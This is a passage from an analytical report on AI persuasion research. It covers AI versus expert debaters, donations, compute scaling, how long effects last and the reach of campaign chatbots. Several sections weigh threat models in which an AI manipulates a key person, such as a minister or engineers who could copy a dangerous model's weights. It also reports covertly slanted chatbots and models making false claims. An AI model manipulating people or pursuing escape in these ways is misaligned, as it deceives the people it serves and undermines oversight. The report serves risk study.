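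The AI's advantage over the best humans therefore seems to come from writing much more in the same time. The experiment can't separate the effect of message length from that of reply speed, because the constraint changed both. But participants' ratings suggest that the amount of information mattered. When the AI was constrained, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the constrained AI seemed more human to them.

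Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained version about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

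This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. An AI that writes five times as much also answers more objections, gives more examples and seems to have made more effort. The 89% figure also describes differences between group averages, which are much easier to predict than one person's response.

The debaters' own figures fit the account less well. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from roughly three per conversation to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 claims but only tied with the debaters. Each of the debaters' claims was therefore apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose their claims more carefully or because readers absorb only so many. When the researchers included the constrained AI in their adjusted comparison, humans were 1.4 points ahead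 at the same claim density, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. Accurate claims predicted persuasive effect less well than claims in general, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that more accurate election bots were no more persuasive. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate.

If the risk comes from mass exposure, skilled humans' tie with the constrained AI is almost as worrying as their defeats. A debater can hold about four conversations of this length in an hour, for £30 plus bonuses, while a company can run thousands of copies of a slowed-down model at once. An AI that only matched a skilled human would still be far cheaper to use on a whole electorate, so the AI's lead of 4 to 8 points is not the main reason a campaign would choose it.

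### Raising money

The AI had beaten the experts by providing information, but in the petition experiments this had been the weakest way to get signatures. The researchers therefore had good reason to doubt that the AI would also win when participants had to give something up.

In the fourth experiment they tested this with donations to the charity Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before. Their opponent, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

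In the revised paper, participants who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than those who talked to a canvasser, or about 15p more each. In the June version, the lead was 10.8 points, the figure Clark repeats. That version also contained the widely quoted claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, based on effects of 17.2 points for the AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, each compared with a neutral conversation. But the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 0 to 12.8 points, so the true ratio could have been well below two or enormous. The difference in points is much more reliable than the ratio.

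According to the June analysis, the AI raised the share of people who gave by 6.0 points and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 points. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven qualities that the researchers thought might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion and helping people plan to act. It had instructions to use only one of these, so it may be good at many techniques without prompting. But people who have just given to charity may also think more highly of whoever asked them, and higher ratings on all seven qualities look a little like general goodwill toward the AI.

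The donation result shows that AI's lead extends from opinion to behaviour, even against people who had raised money for the same charity. But participants gave up little, since the donation came out of a bonus they had just received and could not exceed £1. Few people have a settled reason to refuse Save the Children such a small amount.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

All four experiments used text, which probably favours the AI. Debaters typing 54 words in 95 seconds manage about 34 words a minute, whereas people normally speak at around 150. Typing therefore slows humans considerably, while a talking AI could not speak much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from producing more words, it might shrink or vanish in a spoken conversation. No one has tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that political messages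 are only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, but that evidence compares formats for the same message and doesn't address how fast each side can talk.

The chat software may have added to the handicap. It blocked pasting, which kept out AI-written messages but also stopped debaters from using answers they had prepared. It also stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could do both, and could use an AI to draft messages. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about humans with tools, but the persuaders had almost none during the conversation.

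Participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine, but this probably made little difference. In an experiment with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI argued against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that each person held. It reduced their confidence in the belief about equally whether the researchers had described it to them as an AI tool or as a human expert.

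Trust between people who know each other could make a larger difference. Every human persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was a stranger, and the researchers say the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. A minister gets much of his advice from people he has worked with for years, and a voter may listen to her sister more than to any canvasser. An AI might build similar trust over months of use, but these experiments can't show whether it would, because most of the conversations lasted no more than 15 minutes. The effects had also faded substantially when the researchers measured them again about five to ten months later.

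The experiments lack the high stakes and active resistance of the key-person route. Liu and colleagues' quiz came closest, since participants lost money if they believed a lie and were warned that they might be told one. They still rejected Claude's wrong answers more than half the time, and most of them cared little about the questions. No participant in any of these experiments was guarding a secret, or would have broken a law or betrayed a colleague by agreeing. Nobody asked a model to attempt persuasion of that kind, so the results are not evidence for or against superhuman persuasion in the strong sense.

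## Estimate how much more persuasive models could become

In the experiments against experts, the AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. That could matter in a close election, but it is far too little to make a minister order a strike he opposes. The key-person route is a serious danger mainly if models can become much more persuasive than this. Whether they can depends on what makes a model persuasive and whether the gains level off.

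### Size, training and instructions

The largest study of this question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025). It covers three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments used the usual design, with a control group and ratings before and after the conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds of messages without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

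The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant. They measured size by compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect (plausible range 1.1 to 2.1).

This figure mixes models from companies that used different post-training, the training after the initial stage that shapes how a model behaves. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of freely downloadable models identical post-training. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 points among these models, but only 0.3 points among models that companies had post-trained themselves, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The true figure for the second group could easily be zero.

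Differences in post-training probably hide the effect of size in the companies' models. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the researchers estimated that both had used the same amount of compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

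The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their first method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, had no significant effect. Their second method used a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which replies would be most persuasive. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The second method filtered the chatbot's replies but did not improve its writing.

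The reward model added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two of Meta's Llama models. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg stressed that very small, widely available models can match huge proprietary ones. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore pursue mass exposure without a leading AI company's cooperation, and the company's safeguards wouldn't stop it.

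The reward model added only 0.6 points to the companies' own models. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference. They concluded that post-training matters more than size, but for the strongest models the evidence is mostly the unexplained gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Better methods might still add more, since the reward model only chose among replies that the chatbot had written under the same instructions.

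The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, which is 27% more. Some techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than the basic instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

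Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point, whichever of three methods the researchers used. This fits earlier results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages tailored with a person's data and untailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

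### Facts, true and false

The instruction to use facts worked largely because it increased claim density, which also correlated with the AI's advantage over human experts. In the *Science* experiments, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a persuasive gain of about 0.3 points. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

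Models often made more false claims when they made more claims overall. The researchers' automated fact-checker, which they tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

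The false claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly rather than a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested how persuasive a model that lied freely could be.

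*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides better evidence that facts cause persuasion. It reports two experiments on 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the standard version, an AI argued against the theory with evidence, and average confidence fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11, and average confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

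Removing almost any other feature made no detectable difference. Confidence fell by 11.6 points when the AI was told to inform people rather than persuade them, and by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. In the second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, so some of these features may still help a little. The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including sources, specific details and logical argument.

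Costello and colleagues' result suggests that many conspiracy believers respond to good evidence, which is encouraging. It also gives reason to doubt that the same method would work for a harmful purpose. Most of the theories were false, so the AI had plenty of true evidence to use against them. An AI trying to convince a minister that a peaceful neighbour was about to attack would have to invent evidence or select it very misleadingly, and the minister has intelligence services that can check it.

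### What a hundredfold increase in compute predicts

An earlier experiment suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes how 24 models wrote 720 messages of 150 to 250 words about American policy issues, which were tested on 25,982 US adults, including a control group that read nothing. A message from a model of average size shifted people's views by 5.8 points. But models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, were about as persuasive as the leading models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

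The researchers fitted several curves to these results, and the best-fitting one predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. They also found that the larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the leading models already did perfectly. This may explain why the gains levelled off.

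This forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Under the simpler curve that the researchers had planned to use, every hundredfold increase in model size adds about 5.8 points. That curve predicted the results of models left out of the fitting almost as well, so the difference between 1.25 and 5.8 points is a fair indication of how uncertain the extrapolation is. The 2024 preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* estimated a ceiling of about 12 points, but this might be too low because the researchers had not trained any model to persuade.

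Conversations leave more room for improvement than single messages. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The effect of conversations also showed no sign of levelling off with compute. A straight line, with the same gain for each tenfold increase, fitted the results as well as a curve did. If that trend continues, a hundredfold increase in compute would add about 3.2 points, raising the effect of a model as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o from about 12 points to 15.

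The best combinations of model, training and instructions had already reached that level. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, and found an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. If a hundredfold increase in compute added its full 3.2 points to this, the average would be about 19 points, though nobody has tested whether the gains add up this way. The later experiments against experts used newer models on different issues and found an AI effect of about 13 points, which doesn't suggest that persuasiveness has suddenly accelerated.

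### Why averages say little about one person

A trend in average opinion change is a poor guide to whether an AI could control one person. Suppose that a minister would order a strike only if a conversation moved him at least 60 points, and that the effect varies from person to person along a bell curve, with an average of 12 points and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. All of these figures except the average are invented. About 7 people in 10,000 would then move far enough. If a hundredfold increase in compute raised the average to 15 points, about 13 in 10,000 would. But if the average stayed at 12 and the standard deviation rose to 20, about 82 in 10,000 would.

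The chance of an extreme result therefore depends more on the spread than on the few points that extra compute would add to the average. Experiments measure the average well, but they measure the spread badly because nobody can know how a particular person would have answered without the conversation. In Costello and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of participants' confidence in their conspiracy theory rose from 15.6 points before the standard conversation to 24.6 afterwards. Some of this increase is an artefact of including only people who started at 50 or above, but it probably also reflects some people moving a long way while others hardly moved.

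Control in the strong sense would require a much larger average effect, not just a wide spread. In the same example, the average effect would have to reach 60 points for the AI to have an even chance of persuading a typical person. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that would take about 30 tenfold increases, which is unrealistic. If models ever become that persuasive, most of the gain will have to come from something other than extra compute.

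The trend also concerns opinions, whereas the key-person route depends on getting someone to act. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in Hackenburg and colleagues' first petition experiment, how much participants said they had learned was strongly correlated with how far the AI changed their opinions (0.87), but not with its effect on signing (−0.15). Better use of information may therefore keep increasing opinion change without making models better at getting people to act.

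### Reasons to expect a ceiling

People resist persuasion, especially when they notice it or when the belief matters to them. The *Science* paper mentions influential theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on persuasion. But experiments have found less resistance than one might expect. Even people who rated their conspiracy theory as very or extremely important to their worldview became about 8 points less confident in it. Participants who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds were not detectably harder to persuade.

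However, none of these people would have lost much by agreeing. The quiz in which people came to distrust a misleading AI is probably a better guide to resistance, because bad advice cost them money. So resistance is a fairly weak reason to expect a limit on how much models can change people's opinions, but a much stronger reason to expect a limit on how well they can persuade people to do things that would harm them.

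Human decisions are also chaotic, which is another reason to expect a ceiling. What a minister does on Friday may depend on a phone call, a headline or a quarrel at home, and even a brilliant persuader can't predict all of these. Extra skill would then bring diminishing returns, as it does in long-range political forecasting. The experiments offer little evidence about this, because they measure opinions immediately and in isolation. A persuader in conversation doesn't have to predict everything, since it can respond to each new objection. But in the conspiracy experiment, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation, so responding to objections may add only a little.

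A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that evolution has probably tuned the human mind far more for persuasion than for mathematics, because persuading others has long helped humans reproduce. If so, AI should surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. The contributor also doubts this argument, because language models are already fairly persuasive and because it contradicts Scott Alexander's view that evolution did not push such abilities to their limit.

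The comparison with experts supports part of the evolutionary argument. Skilled debaters tied with an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, as we would expect if humans were already close to the limit of skill for a given number of words. But humans did not evolve to recall evidence on 707 political issues and write 300 words in an instant. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. Evolution may therefore have brought humans close to the limit of persuasive technique, but not of knowledge or speed.

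### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Speed is the AI's clearest advantage, but more speed may not help much. In the experiments against experts, the unconstrained AI's lead over the slowed-down version came to less than 0.2 points per extra claim. That is below the 0.3 points per claim that, if it held without limit, would add 30 points for 100 more claims. In the conspiracy experiment, the AI lost no detectable persuasiveness when the researchers made it write about half as many words and a third fewer claims. People can only read so much in nine minutes, so an AI that writes ten times faster than today's models would probably gain little.

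A long relationship might overcome that limit. A contributor to *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong discussion, argues that AI will eventually become vastly superhuman at persuasion because it can learn each person's secrets, fears and desires. The AI wouldn't have to convince people that an act is right if it could find something else that makes them do it. The contributor doesn't think current models can do this.

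Experiments have found that personalisation has small effects, but they barely test how persuasive an assistant that knows someone well could be. In the *Science* experiments, the models received a participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, at most, nine further items such as age, party and political knowledge. An assistant that had read a minister's email for a year would know which colleague he distrusts and what he is ashamed of, and would have had a year to earn his trust. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a campaign could not transform its results by buying demographic data, but almost no evidence about how persuasive private advisers could become.

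Models could also improve by training on outcomes. The reward model learned from 56,283 short conversations with paid volunteers, while a company whose chatbot sells products could learn from millions of conversations that did or didn't lead to a sale. Training at that scale might achieve far more than picking the best of 12 replies. But it suits the mass-exposure route better than the key-person route, because voters and shoppers are numerous and their choices are easy to record. Very few ministers order strikes, so a developer would have to hope that skill at selling things also worked on ministers. The weak link between changing opinions and getting signatures is some reason to doubt that it would.

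Finally, some individuals may be far more susceptible than the average suggests. In the second conspiracy experiment, 23% of participants who initially believed their theory ended on the disbelieving side of the scale after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-step trust scale. People more willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence also seemed to change more. These differences are moderate, and they identify people who respond to evidence rather than people who would do whatever a chatbot asked.

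Susceptibility matters most when the persuader can choose among many targets. A persuader that needs one particular minister can't switch to someone more susceptible. But suppose any of 500 engineers could copy a dangerous model's weights, and each has a 7 in 10,000 chance of giving in, as in the earlier example. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is about 3 in 10. In practice, an AI that tried to approach all 500 would probably be caught long before it finished, because most of those who refused could report it.

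## Check how long the change lasts

Most of the effects reported so far were measured minutes after a conversation. To find out how much of the change lasts, researchers ask the same people the same question again weeks or months later. They also ask the control group again, because opinions change with the news too.

Some people don't answer the second survey, which can make the change look more lasting than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation moves 50 people by 20 points and doesn't move another 50, so the average effect is 10 points. A month later, the persuaded people are only 10 points from where they started. The true average is now 5, so retention, the share of the effect that remains, is 50%. But 30 of the unmoved people found the conversation dull and don't reply. The average effect among the 70 who do is about 7, so retention appears to be about 70%.

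Researchers can correct this by comparing the same people at both dates. The 70 who replied had an average change of 14.3 points at first and 7.1 at follow-up, so about half of it lasted. This comparison overstates the lasting effect if the people who slipped back furthest are the ones who don't reply. Researchers can be more cautious by assuming that everyone missing has returned to their original opinion, which usually understates the lasting effect.

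### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known claim of lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). It reports the original experiments whose method *Just the Facts* later examined part by part. As in that study, people who were at least 50 out of 100 confident in a conspiracy theory explained their reasons, and an AI, here GPT-4 Turbo, argued against the theory. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model, also for three rounds of messages. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

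In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. Of those who discussed it, 27.4% finished below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second, larger experiment, the effect was 12.3 points. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. The effect was similar, 11 points, in a supplementary sample from a panel of less attentive respondents. It was smaller, about 6 points, among people who rated their theory as most important to their view of the world.

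The researchers followed up only the first experiment, after ten days and again after two months. Average belief differed from its level just after the conversation by 0.6 points at ten days and 0.03 points at two months. The plausible range for the two-month difference was about 2.3 points either way, so the effect is unlikely to have shrunk by much more than a seventh.

Drop-out doesn't seem to explain this. When Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points remained. More people were missing in *Just the Facts*, where about 78% of each group completed a survey roughly 12 days after the conversation. But if the missing 22% had lost the whole effect and the rest had kept theirs, the average would still be about 13 points.

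The data had other problems. *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that a corrected analysis left the direction, statistical significance and substantive size of the results unchanged. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

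*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, corrected in September 2026, now has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses cover 2,044 of them, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The summary still gives a fall in conspiracy belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The point estimates above come from the original analysis, so they may shift a little. The larger weakness is that the claim of durability depends on one experiment with about 750 people, whose beliefs nobody checked after the second month.

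### Political opinions after one to ten months

Changes in political opinion fade much faster. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the first of their *Science* experiments on British policy issues after one month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In the US voter experiment, Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained. The gap between the two opposing bots was only 2.9 points at first, so about 1 point was left.

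*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It is the revised version of the comparison with experts. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. This table shows the effects on those people in points out of 100.

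| | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Plausible range later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The AI's effect was small but detectable, while the human persuaders' effect could easily have been zero. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a change lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness or careless answering, which is a fair point in favour of the original measurements. They preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

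About two thirds of the original participants replied to the follow-up. The share was similar for people who had talked to AI and to humans, and the views of those who replied had shifted about as much in the original conversation as those of participants overall. The AI's lead also remained in statistical checks for drop-out.

About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', although the researchers had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to weigh each claim, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. The difference is very uncertain, since the top of the humans' range, 1.9 points, would be about a quarter of their original effect. The result therefore isn't good evidence that people hold on to what an AI tells them for longer.

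The effect on donations faded even more. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this choice. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 points to 1.4, with a plausible range of −2.2 to 5.0.

### How fast the effect fades

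In the UK study, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If the 12.9-point effect had shrunk by the same 60% every month, about 0.001 points (12.9 × 0.4¹⁰) would have remained after ten months. The measured effect at that point was 1.9 points. Even the bottom of its plausible range, 0.4 points, is higher than the 0.13 points that a constant rate predicts after five months.

The effect therefore seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. On a curve that fits both results, it shrinks by 60% in the first month and then by about 11% of what remains in each of the next nine months.

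| Months since the conversation | Points left, losing 60% every month | Points left, losing 60% and then about 11% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.9 |

The values in the last column between one and ten months are guesses. The one-month and ten-month results come from different studies, and the UK follow-up covered an older model, GPT-4o, in shorter conversations on a different set of issues. A constant loss of 17% a month would also take 12.9 points down to 1.9 in ten months, but 83% of the effect would then remain after one month, about twice the share that remained in the UK study. The newer models' effects may last that much better, but a slowing decay is the simpler explanation.

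We should also expect the fading to slow if people differ in how long they stay persuaded. Perhaps most of those who shift soon go back to their old opinion, while a few change their minds for good. An average shift of 1.9 points could then mean that one person in ten is still 19 points from where they started and the other nine are back where they began.

### Whether repeated conversations would add up

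Many people talk to chatbots every day, so a single conversation may be the wrong unit to measure. Suppose someone has the same persuasive conversation once a month for a year, and each conversation adds its full effect to whatever is left of the earlier ones.

If the effects fade by 60% every month, the total just after the twelfth conversation is 12.9 + 5.2 + 2.1 + 0.8 and so on, or about 21.5 points. Only the last three or four conversations contribute much, and another year of conversations would add almost nothing. If the effects fade along the slower curve, the total is about 48 points, because each conversation's effect stays at several points for months.

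A 48-point change is too large to use as a forecast, because it would move someone who started at 60 to 108 on a scale that stops at 100. A twelfth conversation would mostly repeat arguments the person had heard in the first few. People could also lose trust in the AI, as quiz takers did when they caught Claude arguing for wrong answers. Friends, newspapers and rival campaigns would push back during the year.

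But repetition might slow the fading itself, much as revising a subject several times helps students remember it. An assistant could also make new arguments each month or learn which ones had worked. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations on one subject add up in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the main questions for future work. The answer matters because the two decay curves give totals of 1.7 and 3.7 times the effect of a single conversation.

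### Why corrections may last longer than policy opinions

More than half of the effect on policy opinions had gone a month after the UK conversations, but almost all of the effect on conspiracy beliefs remained two months after the conspiracy conversations. The delay was longer for the conspiracy beliefs, so a shorter wait can't explain why the effect on them lasted better.

One explanation is that a correction removes a reason for the belief. If someone believes that the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to wave, and learns that a rod along the top edge held it out, the flag stops being evidence and doesn't become evidence again a month later. An opinion about the state pension age, by contrast, depends on what people think is fair, what they can afford and what is in the news. There are respectable arguments on both sides, so someone who heard only one side from a chatbot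 will soon hear the other.

Facts alone aren't enough to make a change last. The AI that beat the experts relied mainly on information, and its effect still shrank by about six sevenths. Whether later experience supports the new belief may matter more. People who give up a false theory will probably come across evidence for their new view, whereas people who adopt a contested policy opinion will meet arguments against it.

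Participants in the conspiracy experiments also had to write out their reasons before the AI answered them, which may have made them think harder than people do when they only rate a policy. The conversations themselves may have taught people a more general way of judging such claims. In the first experiment, each conversation focused on only one theory, but belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by an average of 3 points afterward.

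New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two further experiments, run soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about these events. The results suggest that one conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events, but they are far from showing that this effect lasts for years.

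The experiments differ in country, model, subject and more, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. The explanation based on later experience would be somewhat reassuring if correct. If an AI talked people into a false belief, the evidence they met afterwards would contradict it, so the belief might not last as well as a correction does. But if they joined a community that shared the belief, they might hear little except agreement.

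### What durability means for each route

For mass exposure, timing matters because changes in political opinion seem to fade fastest in the first month. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations in the last few days before a vote, when everyone else is also competing for voters' attention. A company that wanted to shift public opinion over several years would have to keep the conversations going. The owner of a popular chatbot could do this more easily than a campaign because its users come back on their own.

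How long the change lasts matters much less when the harm comes from a single act. The people who gave part of their bonus to Save the Children were no more generous a few months later, but the charity kept the money. A petition signature or a vote also still counts after the person changes their mind. So using AI to get people to act once may be more efficient than using it to change their opinions permanently.

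On the key-person route, the target has to stay persuaded only until the act is done, so rapid fading gives almost no protection. It would help only where the act takes a long time, as when an official must cooperate with a fraud for months, or where the rules impose a delay. If a minister had to confirm an order a month later, much of the persuasion might have worn off, assuming he responded like the participants in the UK study. But few orders to strike can wait a month, and the experiments on policy opinions don't show how much fades overnight. A delay would also achieve little if the minister kept consulting the same AI adviser every morning, since it could renew the effect before it faded.

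## Find out how many people are reached outside experiments

Researchers paid nearly all the people in these experiments to complete a conversation, so reach was close to 100%. Outside an experiment, most people never start such a conversation, and those who do can leave after one line. There is less evidence on what people do when they aren't paid to take part than on persuasive effect, and it is newer, with much of it dating from the second half of 2026.

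### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports the most direct test, a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation, much like those in the survey experiments.

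Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes/no question about the policy. Assuming ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the covert chatbot would have moved people by 1 point and the open conversation by 11. An 11-point shift would be close to the effects in the large British experiments, so the people in this study were probably no harder to persuade than other people.

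The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be roughly 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, depending on how much adjusting for people's earlier opinions improved precision. The true effect could then be slightly negative, or as high as about 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

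To interpret the covert chatbot's average effect, we need to know how often the subject came up. An average of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that one user in ten mentioned the policy and moved by 0.34 while the other nine didn't move at all, or that every user mentioned it and moved by 0.034. In the first case, covert persuasion works almost as well as open persuasion but the subject seldom comes up, and a company could make the effect much stronger by steering conversations towards it. In the second case, covert persuasion is weak, perhaps because a slanted remark in an answer about something else contains far fewer factual claims than a ten-minute argument.

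The comparison may also slightly overstate the open conversation's advantage. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect was presumably still fresh, while some of the covert chatbot's influence had had weeks to fade. But if the open conversation lost 60% of its effect in a month, as GPT-4o's did in Britain, its effect would still be about four times the covert chatbot's.

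Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The argument is strong for assistants that argue covertly about one policy for two months. The study's design even favored persuasion in one respect, because the chatbot always argued against the user's existing view, and people who start out opposed usually move furthest. The result is less informative about a company that slanted its chatbot for years, on many subjects at once, or let it raise politics unprompted. Some users also start openly persuasive conversations themselves by asking a chatbot which side is right.

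### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

A chatbot company already has an audience, but a political campaign has to find people willing to listen to its message. In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some campaigns tried to reach such people with AI-written text messages.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns giving a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used one of these systems, though he described himself as fairly opposed to AI.

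By the end of October, the firm Vector Political had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 85 texts. In July, one of its partners gave more detailed figures in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). He said that 5–10% of people replied and that 10–20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. The table applies these rates to an imaginary 100,000 voters.

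| Stage | Rate | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign sends a text | | 100,000 |
| Voter replies | 5–10% | 5,000–10,000 |
| Voter exchanges ten or more texts | 10–20% of those who reply | 500–2,000 |

Between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted had anything like the conversations in the experiments. These rates come from a company that sells the service, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. In one campaign Tadepalli describes, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied at all.

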